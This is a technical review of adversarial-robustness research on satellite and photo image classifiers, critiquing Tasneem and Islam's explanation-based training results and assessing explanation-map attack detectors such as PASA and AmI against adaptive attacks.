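Boopathy and colleagues developed Int and Int2 on handwritten digits and photographs. In *Improve Adversarial Robustness of AI Models in Remote Sensing*, Tasneem and Islam (2024) tried both methods on EuroSAT and AID and combined them with data augmentation. Their most striking result is a EuroSAT network that classifies 80% of clean images correctly and 22.1% when an attacker may change every pixel value by 10/255. Other figures in the paper contradict that result, and the remaining gains in robustness are smaller and come with a large loss of accuracy on clean images.

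### Eighteen networks for each dataset

Tasneem and Islam compared ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and the four methods that penalise changes in explanation maps (Int, Int2, Int-Adv and Int2-Adv). They trained networks with each of these six methods on the original images, on images with ordinary augmentation (rotating, shifting, shearing, zooming and flipping), and on images augmented with SaliencyMix, which pastes the most eye-catching part of one image into another. This gave 18 networks for each dataset.

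All the networks have the three-layer design that Boopathy and colleagues used for their smaller experiments, with 16, 32 and 100 filters. Each has roughly 167,000 weights, less than 1% as many as a ResNet-50. Each cell of the last layer responds to an area 34 pixels wide, which is over half the width of a EuroSAT patch but only about a sixth of the width of an AID image, even after Tasneem and Islam shrank the AID images to 200×200 pixels. Without a defence, the network reached 88% accuracy on clean EuroSAT images and 71.5% on clean AID images, about 11 and 23 points less than the pretrained ResNet-50 of Helber and colleagues.

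Tasneem and Islam trained on 70% of the images and tested on the other 30% (8,100 images for EuroSAT and 3,000 for AID). They mention no separate validation images, so they may have used the test images to choose the training settings. During training, the attack took ten steps of 2/255. Boopathy and colleagues used the same steps on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, but Tasneem and Islam do not state their training budget or how many steps the test attack took. They give a regularisation weight of 0.001 but do not make clear whether it applies to the explanation penalty, for which Boopathy and colleagues chose 0.01.

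The table gives EuroSAT accuracies in per cent, first on clean images and then under PGD at 10/255.

| Training | No augmentation | Ordinary augmentation | SaliencyMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88 → 0 | 91 → 0 | 91 → 0.02 |
| Adversarial training | 80.5 → 1.5 | 75 → 3.7 | 76 → 4 |
| Int | 52.5 → 14 | 57 → 22 | 80 → 2 |
| Int-Adv | 45.5 → 21.5 | 52 → 26.3 | 53 → 24.5 |
| Int2 | 51.5 → 17.5 | 60 → 23 | 80 → 22.1 |
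| Int2-Adv | 48.4 → 21.9 | 53 → 26 | 52 → 24 |

### The case for combining them

Without augmentation, all four explanation-based networks did much better than adversarial training at 10/255. On AID they did better at every budget from 2/255 upwards, though at 10/255 the best of them, Int2-Adv, scored only 6.7%, against 1.9% for adversarial training. These results fit the earlier finding by Boopathy and colleagues that their methods did best against large changes.

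On EuroSAT, adding ordinary augmentation raised each explanation-based network's clean accuracy by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points and its accuracy under attack by 4.1 to 8 points. With SaliencyMix, Int2 appeared to regain most of the clean accuracy it had lost to the explanation penalty while keeping its robustness. Tasneem and Islam conclude that explanation-based training with SaliencyMix gives the best balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

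In Tasneem and Islam's EuroSAT example, an attack made the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one label a river as annual crop, and their class activation maps changed visibly. The maps of the four explanation-based networks hardly changed. Tasneem and Islam acknowledge that the training is slow and that they tested only PGD, FGSM and BIM, so the networks might still fail against other attacks, such as patches.

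Augmentation alone gave almost no protection. With any of the augmentations, the ordinarily trained EuroSAT networks kept at most 3% accuracy at 2/255 and 0.2% at 4/255. On AID, the highest accuracies were 7.6% and 2.3%, both with SaliencyMix. A better attack could only lower these accuracies.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Int2-Adv without augmentation mislabels more than half of clean EuroSAT images. Under a 2/255 attack, its accuracy is 41.5%, compared with 62.5% for adversarial training. Adversarial training is therefore more accurate under that attack than Int2-Adv is on clean images. At 4/255, however, adversarial training falls to 30.5%, below Int2-Adv at 35% and Int at 41%.

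For a land-cover mapper who expects a mix of clean images and images attacked at 10/255, Int2-Adv produces more correct labels overall only if more than 61% of the images are attacked. A mapper guarding a few particular plots will care more about the attacked images, but Int2-Adv labels only 21.9% of those correctly, which is not much help.

At 10/255, Int2-Adv still beats a model that always gives the same answer, which scores 11.1% on EuroSAT and 4.2% on AID. On EuroSAT, adversarial training drops to 9.9% at 6/255 and stays below 11.1% from there on, so Int2-Adv's large lead at 10/255 is over a baseline that does worse than always giving the same answer.

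The baseline also looks weak when its unaugmented EuroSAT results at 8/255 are compared with those of Boopathy and colleagues, who trained the same three-layer design on CIFAR-10.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EuroSAT, clean | EuroSAT, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.5% | 28.5% | 80.5% | 3.5% |
| Int2 | 47.0% | 26.0% | 51.5% | 23.5% |
| Int2-Adv | 39.5% | 29.5% | 48.4% | 26.0% |

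The two explanation-based methods score about the same under attack on both datasets. Adversarial training falls from 28.5% on one dataset to 3.5% on the other, so Int2-Adv's lead over it grows from 1 point to 22.5. This gap may be real, since the datasets differ, but it could also arise if the baseline was trained with too small a perturbation budget. That would fit its high clean accuracy, decent results at 2/255 and near-zero accuracy at 8/255. If the explanation-based networks were trained with a larger budget than the baseline, the comparison reflects the effect of the budget as well as that of the explanation maps.

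Sampling error may matter here too. Of the 35 accuracies for the five defended EuroSAT networks without augmentation, 31 are whole or half percentages. A test on 200 images, the number Boopathy and colleagues used, can produce only such values. Tasneem and Islam may have done the same in this part of the experiment, although rounding by hand would produce the same pattern. With 200 images, the margin of error on 21.9% would be about 6 points. The lead over adversarial training is far larger than that, but a gain of 4 or 5 points from ordinary augmentation is within that margin.

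With ordinary augmentation, the clean accuracy of adversarial training fell from 80.5% to 75% on EuroSAT and from 61% to 59.9% on AID. These results contradict Tasneem and Islam's statement that augmentation raised clean accuracy for every method.

### Int2 and SaliencyMix under other attacks

Tasneem and Islam also attacked their SaliencyMix networks with FGSM and BIM to see whether the robustness carried over. The results contradict the PGD results in several ways. The explanations below are unconfirmed inferences from the published figures. The table shows the EuroSAT results in per cent.

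| Training, with SaliencyMix | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | FGSM, 2/255 | BIM, 2/255 | PGD, 10/255 | FGSM, 10/255 | BIM, 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 76 | 59 | 60.2 | 59.1 | 4 | 12.3 | 4.5 |
| Int | 80 | 55 | 56.9 | 54.7 | 2 | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| Int-Adv | 53 | 47.9 | 48.1 | 47.9 | 24.5 | 31 | 24.5 |
| Int2 | 80 | 56 | 57.2 | 55.6 | 22.1 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| Int2-Adv | 52 | 47 | 58.8 | 58 | 24 | 18.3 | 5.5 |

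PGD and BIM should do similar damage, and single-step FGSM less. The first three rows follow this pattern. In the Int2 row, however, accuracy is 2.1% under BIM but 22.1% under PGD, and even FGSM does more harm than PGD. Tasneem and Islam note that FGSM and BIM left lower accuracies than PGD on EuroSAT but still conclude that the robustness transfers to unseen attacks. If all three attacks hit the same network, they should have concluded that its accuracy at 10/255 is at most 2.1%.

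A lost digit would turn 22.1 into 2.1, but it wouldn't explain the rest of the row, where accuracy is 42.2% under PGD and 25.6% under BIM at 4/255, and 27.6% and 3.8% at 8/255. Gradient masking is also unlikely, because both attacks follow the same gradients. A general fault in the PGD software is possible, because the paper's formula for PGD omits the sign function, which could make the steps far too small. But the same attack reduced the accuracy of undefended networks to almost zero and agreed with BIM on three of the defended ones.

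A mix-up of results fits the numbers better. Int2 has almost the same accuracy as Int on clean images and at 2/255. From 4/255 onwards, its PGD figures resemble those of Int2 with ordinary augmentation, which are 43% at 4/255, 29% at 8/255 and 23% at 10/255. The row may therefore combine results from two networks, one accurate on clean images and the other more robust. Among the other 17 EuroSAT networks, none with a clean accuracy of 75% or more kept more than 4% accuracy at 10/255, and none that kept more than 20% had a clean accuracy above 60%. Alternatively, the PGD row may be right and the FGSM and BIM rows may belong to another network. The 80% and 22.1% could then both be real, but the published tests would not include a second attack on that network.

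Int2-Adv has a different problem, which is that it scores higher under attack than on clean images. Its accuracy is 58.8% under FGSM and 58% under BIM at 2/255, but only 52% on clean images. The FGSM and BIM figures are consistent with each other and would be normal for a network with a clean accuracy of 75% or 80%. The most likely explanation is that the software attacked a different network from the one whose clean accuracy is in the table, which would also explain why Int2-Adv scores 24% under PGD and 5.5% under BIM.

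Int with SaliencyMix has consistent but poor results, scoring lower under PGD than adversarial training with SaliencyMix at every budget. When SaliencyMix replaced the original images, Int's clean accuracy rose from 52.5% to 80%, while its accuracy at 10/255 fell from 14% to 2%. Boopathy and colleagues found that a lighter explanation penalty raises clean accuracy and lowers accuracy under attack, so a change in the penalty or the training budget could have caused both shifts. On AID, Int's clean accuracy rose by only 1.4 points with SaliencyMix.

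Int-Adv is the only explanation-based network that stays well above 11.1% accuracy under all three attacks. Its accuracies under PGD and BIM match to a tenth of a point at all six budgets. This is expected if PGD started from the original image, because it would then be the same attack as BIM. If PGD started from random points, one row of results is probably a copy of the other. Int-Adv is also weak evidence that SaliencyMix helps, because the network did slightly better with ordinary augmentation, with 26.3% accuracy under PGD at 10/255 and 52% on clean images.

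Some entries are typing errors. The ordinary network's accuracy under FGSM at 2/255 is listed as 98%, although it is 91% on clean images and 3.3% at 4/255. Another cell reads "0.28.7%". These errors are easy to correct and don't affect the main comparisons.

### Repeated figures on AID

The AID results under BIM are supposed to come from networks trained with SaliencyMix. Of the 36 accuracies under attack, 29 are identical to those of the unaugmented networks under PGD. Two of the other seven differ only in that their digits are swapped (8.9 and 9.8, 7.8 and 8.7). Separately trained networks would almost never agree this closely on 3,000 images.

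The FGSM results also appear to come from the unaugmented networks. FGSM should leave accuracy at least as high as PGD does, and all 36 figures fit this if they belong to the unaugmented networks, but eight do not if they belong to the SaliencyMix networks. The clean accuracy listed for adversarial training beside these attacks is 61%, which matches the unaugmented network and not the SaliencyMix network, which had 60%. Tasneem and Islam probably ran both attacks on the unaugmented networks or copied the wrong results. In either case, the paper has no results from a second attack on any augmented AID network.

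The PGD results on AID show little benefit from augmentation at large budgets. At 10/255, Int2-Adv scores 6.7% on the original images, 6.9% with ordinary augmentation and 7% with SaliencyMix. Tasneem and Islam count the rise from 6.7% to 7% as an improvement, but it amounts to nine more correct answers on 3,000 images, which is within the 0.9-point margin of error. At 4/255 the rise is larger, from 24.2% to 26.5% with SaliencyMix, and may be real. The AID figures also contain errors, such as the accuracy of adversarial training with SaliencyMix rising from 1.1% at 9/255 to 2.8% at the larger budget of 10/255.

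### No replication so far

As of October 2026, no correction or independent replication of the study seems to have appeared. *MTFM*, a later paper by Islam (Rogannagari and Islam, 2025), uses EuroSAT and AID again, but with larger networks and without Int, Int2 or SaliencyMix. It transfers robustness from adversarially trained networks to new ones, then tests the new networks with patches. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on AID, with a patch covering about 8% of the image.

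| Training | Clean | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.73% | 3.97% |
| Adversarial training on AID | 84.87% | 45.93% |
| Robust EuroSAT network, retrained on AID | 88.0% | 81.52% |
| MTFM, with one accurate and one robust teacher network | 90.01% | 76.66% |

In this experiment adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 7 points, and the two transfer methods lower it by less. These losses are far smaller than those of the explanation-based networks, though the comparison is loose because the networks and attacks differ. The attacker computed the patch on an undefended network, without knowing the defence, so an adaptive attack might do more damage. Rogannagari and Islam use explanation maps only to inspect the finished networks. The maps show that the ordinary network relies on the patch, while the MTFM network relies more on the rest of the image.

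Two other works are related, but neither repeats any of these tests. *Defense Approaches against Adversarial Attacks on Remote Sensing Applications*, an abstract from Islam's group, describes a comparison of several defences but gives no figures. *XAI-Driven Resilient Image Classification in the Presence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), by other researchers, uses SHAP to select features for recognising aircraft in overhead images. SHAP is a method that divides a model's output among its input features.

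### The rerun that would decide

The quickest check is to rerun all the tests on the saved network that combines Int2 with SaliencyMix, in a single run on all 8,100 EuroSAT test images. This run would measure clean accuracy, apply PGD and BIM with the same budget and step size, and count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks. If accuracy at 10/255 is near 2%, the main argument for combining the two methods no longer holds. If it stays near 22%, the network is worth testing with AutoAttack, a transfer attack and larger budgets. If the saved network no longer exists, another group can train a new one from Boopathy and colleagues' published code.

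That check would not show whether the explanation maps contribute anything. Testing this would require training the same network adversarially at several budgets, say 2, 4, 8 and 12/255, with ordinary augmentation and several random seeds, then comparing Int-Adv with the network whose clean accuracy is closest to Int-Adv's 52%. If that network also keeps about 26% accuracy at 10/255, the explanation penalty added nothing beyond what a larger training budget would have provided. The CIFAR-10 results for adversarial training on the three-layer network make this outcome quite likely. If Int-Adv stays several points ahead, including under AutoAttack, the EuroSAT results would be the first good evidence that stable maps make a satellite-image model more robust.

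## Detecting attacked images by their explanations

An attack that changes a network's answer can also visibly change its explanation map, as in Tasneem and Islam's river example. Several research groups have tried to use such changes to detect attacks. They reason that an attacked image gets its label for unusual reasons, so its explanation map should look unusual too. The detector leaves the classifier unchanged and either rejects suspicious images or passes them to a person.

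The detector has no original image to compare with, because anyone who had the original could classify that instead. It has to determine from a single image whether the explanation map is normal. Boopathy and colleagues' lower bound on explanation discrepancy therefore helps little, because it concerns the difference between the maps of the original and attacked images.

A detector's detection rate is the share of attacked images it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags. Setting it to flag images more readily raises both rates, and a detector that flags every image scores 100% on both. Many papers also report the AUC, which is the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more likely to be attacked than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

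### Tests based on spread, masking and noise

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measures how widely the values in an explanation map are spread. Its explanation method, leave-one-out, sets one pixel value at a time to zero, reruns the classifier and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. The test then measures the range that contains the middle half of the results. If that range runs from 0 to 0.01 on typical clean images and from −0.04 to 0.06 on a new image, the new image is suspicious.

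This simple version misses attacks that make the classifier very confident in the wrong label. Yang and colleagues therefore added maps for neurons in the middle layers, where they still found signs of uncertainty. They then trained a small model to combine the measurements, using 1,000 attacked images and their originals, so its training data included examples of the attack it was later tested on.

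Leave-one-out is also slow. It takes 12,288 runs of the classifier per patch, so checking all 29,241 whole EuroSAT-sized patches in a Sentinel-2 scene of 10,980 by 10,980 pixels would take about 359 million runs, not counting the middle layers.

*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019) detects attacked images by blacking out the pixels that contributed most to the label, according to integrated gradients, and checking whether the label changes. On ImageNet photographs, hiding the top 0.4% of pixels changed the label of 71% to 97% of digitally attacked images, depending on the attack. In a EuroSAT image, 0.4% would be 16 pixels. The test also detected 98% to nearly 100% of successful patch attacks, because most of the important pixels lay inside the patch.

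However, hiding the same share of pixels changed the label of 33% of clean photographs, and hiding only 0.1% of pixels still changed the label of 18%. A detector that flags every changed label would therefore raise a false alarm on about a fifth to a third of clean photographs.

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2020) detect attacked images with a trained network instead of a fixed rule. The network learns to distinguish clean from attacked images by their SHAP signatures, which are the SHAP values of units inside the classifier. Detectors of this type need attacked images for training, and an attacker can try to fool both the detector and the classifier.

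PASA, a method that Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, designed to avoid training a second network, works as follows:

1. It computes the classifier's scores for all classes and an integrated-gradients map.
2. It adds random noise to the image and computes both again.
3. It adds up the absolute changes in the scores, and separately those in the map.
4. It compares the two totals with thresholds learned from clean images.

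The paper describes the last step in two ways. In one place, PASA rejects an image if either total fails its threshold, and in another only if both do. The first rule produces more false alarms. Bhusal and colleagues also chose the amount of noise based on how well PASA detected attacked images, so the method is not entirely independent of the attacks used to test it.

The table gives detection rates in per cent at three false-alarm rates. The attackers did not take the detectors into account.

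| Detector | Images and network | Attack | 1% false alarms | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-LOO | CIFAR-10, ResNet | C&W | 86 | 98 | 99 |
| ML-LOO | CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGD | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| ML-LOO | CIFAR-100, DenseNet | C&W | 7 | 66 | 88 |
| PASA | CIFAR-10, ResNet | C&W, 0.15 of full range | 82.2 | 97.8 | 99.7 |
| PASA | CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGD, 8/255 | 12.8 | 25.2 | 52.0 |
| PASA | CIFAR-10, ResNet | BIM, 8/255 | 3.2 | 10.9 | 37.7 |
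| PASA | ImageNet, ResNet | PGD, 8/255 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| PASA | ImageNet, ResNet | BIM, 8/255 | 14.7 | 16.3 | 19.0 |

In the last two rows, PASA caught 99% of the PGD images but 15% of the BIM images at the same budget, even though the two attacks are nearly the same. PGD ran for 40 steps and BIM for ten. The extra steps probably pushed the PGD images further into the wrong class, where noise affects them less, and PASA flags images that are unusually stable. If so, an attacker could avoid detection most of the time by stopping earlier.

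Bhusal and colleagues also report that PASA has an AUC of only 0.59 for a PGD attack that limits the total size of the change rather than the change to each pixel. They state that PASA doesn't work directly on patches, which rules it out for the aircraft analyst, whose main worry is printed patches.

### Which maps look suspicious

An attack can shift the same measure in opposite directions on different datasets. With PASA's noise test, attacked handwritten digits changed more than clean ones, but attacked CIFAR-10 photographs changed less. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, found a similar reversal when they measured the spread of map values. Their best rule for CIFAR-10 flagged images with a spread below 0.75 and caught 93.5% of PGD images. For digits, a rule using the same measure flagged images with a spread above 0.011 and caught 82.4%. Anyone using such a test on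 EuroSAT would first have to find out which direction indicates an attack there.

Detection also depends on the explanation method. In the same study, the spread of integrated gradients did not differ statistically significantly between clean and attacked images. The PASA paper, which has the same first author, later retested a simplified ML-LOO with integrated gradients and reported an average AUC of 0.61 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. This is a poor test of the original ML-LOO, because Yang and colleagues found that leave-one-out worked best and added the middle layers to catch confident attacks.

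Bhusal and colleagues interviewed two security experts for the 2022 study, who disagreed about whether the clean and attacked maps looked different. One saw little difference. One of the two also warned that an attacker could adapt the attack to control how the map values are spread.

### The AmI dispute

AmI, short for "Attacks Meet Interpretability", is the best-known case of an explanation-based detector that failed against a determined attacker. Tao and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2018. They designed it to protect a face-recognition network, on the assumption that a correct answer should depend on features people can recognise, such as eyes, noses and mouths.

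Tao and colleagues looked for neurons tied to these features by swapping, for example, the nose in one photograph for a nose from another. They kept the neurons whose activation changed when the feature changed and stayed steady when everything else changed. AmI then runs a second copy of the network that strengthens these neurons and weakens the others. If the two networks match the photograph to different people, AmI rejects it.

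*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concluded that AmI is not robust. Carlini's attack picked a wrong person at random and, without considering the second network, computed a change to the photograph that made the original network confidently name that person. The attack succeeded if the second network happened to name the same person, and otherwise it started again with another target. It eventually succeeded on every photograph, after a median of 25 attempts, with changes limited to 0.01 of the full pixel range, or about 2.6/255.

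AmI's detection rate against this attack was therefore 0%, and it falsely rejected 9.9% of clean photographs. Tao and colleagues provided the budget in private correspondence because their paper had not stated one.

A median of 25 attempts means that AmI stopped most individual attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of passing, that chance would be about 2.7%. The high detection rates in the AmI paper and Carlini's 0% can both be right because they describe different attackers. An attacker with a copy of the detector can test attempts privately and submit only the image that passes. An attacker who has to submit every attempt to the real system would typically be rejected about two dozen times first, which someone might notice.

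#### Retuning the detector

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, defended the method in part. They found that its results depended heavily on one setting, β, which controls how much AmI strengthens the chosen neurons. AmI multiplies the output of each chosen neuron by

2.15 − e^(−x/β)

where x is how far the output lies above the minimum, in standard deviations. A neuron with x = 5 is multiplied by 1.23 if β is 60, the default, and by 1.78 if β is 5. A lower β therefore makes the second network differ more from the original.

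With the default β, Ma and colleagues could not reproduce the published detection rates. They measured 66% for FGSM instead of 91%, and 19% for one patch attack instead of 97%. They matched the published figures only by choosing β separately for different attacks, with values from 8 to 19. They took this as evidence that Tao and colleagues had tuned β without reporting it. A defender can't tune β this way without knowing in advance which attack will come.

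Ma and colleagues then used Carlini's code to generate 6,705 attacked images. With β at 60, they confirmed that some images passed undetected. With β at 5, AmI detected all of those images, and they concluded that it could still detect Carlini's attack.

Ma and colleagues' strongest point is that Carlini may have tested a different version of AmI from the one that produced the published results. But he used the settings in the released code, and Tao and colleagues were responsible for stating which settings they had used. Ma and colleagues also object that Carlini considered only missed attacks, but he did report the 9.9% false-alarm rate.

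The retuning results do not show whether the detector would withstand an attacker who knows the new setting, because the 6,705 images were computed using only the original network. An attacker who knows that β is 5 can build the same second network and look for a change that fools both. Neither the 2023 paper nor its sequel tests such an attack. Carlini had expected an attack aimed at the detector to be much more efficient than his own.

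#### The false alarms

The 2023 paper gives no false-alarm rate for the new setting. Ma and Ye (2025) published the counts below in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*. They also criticised the original AmI evaluation for testing only attacked images, which hides false alarms.

| Result | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network right, image accepted | 4,241 | 437 |
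| Original network right, image flagged | 10 | 4,948 |
| Original network wrong, image flagged | 10 | 1,320 |
| Original network wrong, image accepted | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 4,264 | 6,705 |

With β at 5, AmI flagged every image that fooled the original network, but it also flagged 92% (4,948 of 5,385) of the images that the network still identified correctly. The second network had changed so much that its outputs differed from the original's on almost every image. Ma and Ye report a 100% detection rate and don't discuss the other 4,948 flagged images.

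These 5,385 images are failed attacks, not clean photographs, so 92% is not strictly a false-alarm rate. At β = 60, the same calculation gives 0.2%, far below the 9.9% that Carlini reported for clean photographs. Still, a detector that rejects 92% of correctly identified faces is unlikely to be usable on clean ones.

The counts are also inconsistent. The setting affects only the second network, so the number of images that fool the original network should be the same in both columns, but it is 13 at β = 60 and 1,320 in the other column. The run at β = 60 covers only 4,264 of the 6,705 images, and most of those that fooled the classifier must be among the missing ones. The paper does not explain why, so readers cannot tell how many attacked images would have passed at the default setting.

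Ma and Ye also found that AmI gave different results on different operating systems and deep learning frameworks, though they tested only a few images on each. Their papers are better read as evidence that AmI is fragile than as a rebuttal of Carlini.

### Fooling the classifier and the explanation together

An attacker can also try to make the explanation map look harmless. ADV², described by Zhang and others in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, tries to find a small change to the image that produces both a wrong label and a harmless-looking map. According to Bhusal and colleagues, the attack achieved an overlap of only about 50% on simple gradient maps, measured as the area marked as important in both maps divided by the area marked in either.

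They designed a similar attack on PASA and ran it on a CIFAR-10 ResNet with a perturbation limit of 0.1 of the full pixel range, or about 25/255. They tested three versions, designed to reproduce the original image's explanation map, its class scores, or both. All three fooled the classifier on every image.

| What the attack tried to imitate | Classifier fooled | PASA's AUC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
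| Nothing (ordinary PGD) | 100% | 0.98 | 0.065 s |
| The original map | 100% | 0.75 | 26.21 s |
| The original class scores | 100% | 0.76 | 0.32 s |
| Both | 100% | 0.69 | 28.33 s |

Bhusal and colleagues consider an AUC of 0.69 competitive and stress that the combined attack took over 400 times as long as PGD. But it still took only half a minute, which is a short wait for someone who wants to hide one aircraft. Imitating the class scores took only a third of a second and weakened the detector almost as much as imitating the map.

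An AUC of 0.69 is also of little practical use. The adaptive test results don't include detection rates at fixed false-alarm rates. As a rough estimate, if PASA's scores for clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, it would detect about 5% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate and 28% at a 10% rate.

The attack that imitated only the map reached an average overlap of 43%. For two areas of equal size, this means about 60% of each lies inside the other. Bhusal and colleagues argue that PASA can use the remaining difference. However, PASA has no access to the original map, and the attacker doesn't need to reproduce it. To pass off a truck as a ship, the attacker only needs a map that behaves like an ordinary ship's.

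A stronger attack may exist. PASA measures how far the scores and the map move when it adds noise, but none of the three attacks tried to control that movement directly. Imitating the original scores also conflicts with producing a wrong label, since the original scores favour the right one. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this conflict by imitating a genuine image of another class. The 0.69 is therefore only an upper limit on PASA's performance against the best attacker.

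### False alarms in a full scene

These papers test their detectors on handwritten digits, photographs and faces, not on satellite, aerial or radar images. A land-cover mapper therefore can't use their detection rates for EuroSAT, whether or not the attacker knows about the detector. Their false-alarm rates can still show how much work a detector might create.

Suppose an attacker has altered ten of the 29,241 patches in a Sentinel-2 scene, and the rates measured on photographs and faces apply.

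| Source of the rates | False-alarm rate | Altered patches flagged | Clean patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmI against Carlini's attack | 9.9% | 0 of 10 | 2,894 |
| PASA against C&W, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 8 of 10 | 292 |
| PASA against PGD at 8/255, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 5 of 10 | 2,923 |
| Masking 0.4% of pixels, against PGD | 33% | 7 of 10 | 9,646 |

At 30 seconds per patch, an analyst would need about 24 hours to check AmI's 2,894 alarms and would find no attacks. Even in the best row, only 8 of 300 alarms are real, and the attacker in that row did not know about PASA. Most scenes will contain no attack, so every alarm in them will be false. An analyst who sees hundreds of false alarms for each real one may well stop checking.

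A user who cares about only part of the scene would have fewer false alarms to check. At a false-alarm rate of 9.9%, a mapper who monitors 50 protected plots, each within one patch, would get about five per scene. The mapper could also wait for the next satellite pass and check only the patches flagged on both dates. If false alarms were independent between dates, this would reduce the 2,900 false alarms across a whole scene to fewer than 300. But the same unusual fields would probably trigger the detector both times, and an attacker who altered only one of the two images would escape detection.

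### Harmless changes also move the maps

Some false alarms may come from ordinary variation in the images. In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, Tětková and Hansen (2023) took 391 photographs that a ResNet-50 classified correctly and gradually changed their brightness, hue, saturation, rotation, scale or position. For rotation, scale and position, they transformed the original explanation map in the same way before comparing it with the new one, so a map that followed the object counted as stable.

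They divided the map's stability score by the stability score of the model's prediction, so a ratio below 1 means the map was less stable than the prediction. Across eight explanation methods and six types of change, 42 of the 48 ratios were below 1. The table shows some of them.

| Explanation method | Brightness | Hue | Rotation | Shift in position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.127 | 0.246 |
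| Integrated gradients | 0.478 | 0.636 | 0.209 | 0.327 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (most stable version) | 0.923 | 1.053 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.005 | 1.028 | 0.819 | 0.875 |

Integrated gradients, which both PASA and the masking test use, did badly on rotation, and overhead images routinely vary in orientation and colour. Switching to guided backpropagation, the most stable method, doesn't solve the problem. It is stable partly because it depends little on the model and mostly reconstructs the image, so its maps may reveal little about why the model chose a label.

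Data augmentation did not make the explanation maps noticeably more stable either. Tětková and Hansen compared a network trained with a wide range of augmentations with one trained only on crops, flips and erased patches, and found negligible differences in how much the maps changed with brightness. Augmentation may train a network to assign the same label to an airport when the image is rotated, without keeping the explanation for that label the same.

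These results don't necessarily mean that a detector would raise false alarms, because a map can change a great deal while the spread of its values stays the same, and a detector that measures only the spread would not respond. A direct test would count how often the detector's decision changes across all eight flipped and rotated versions of clean EuroSAT patches, and across images of the same places from other dates.
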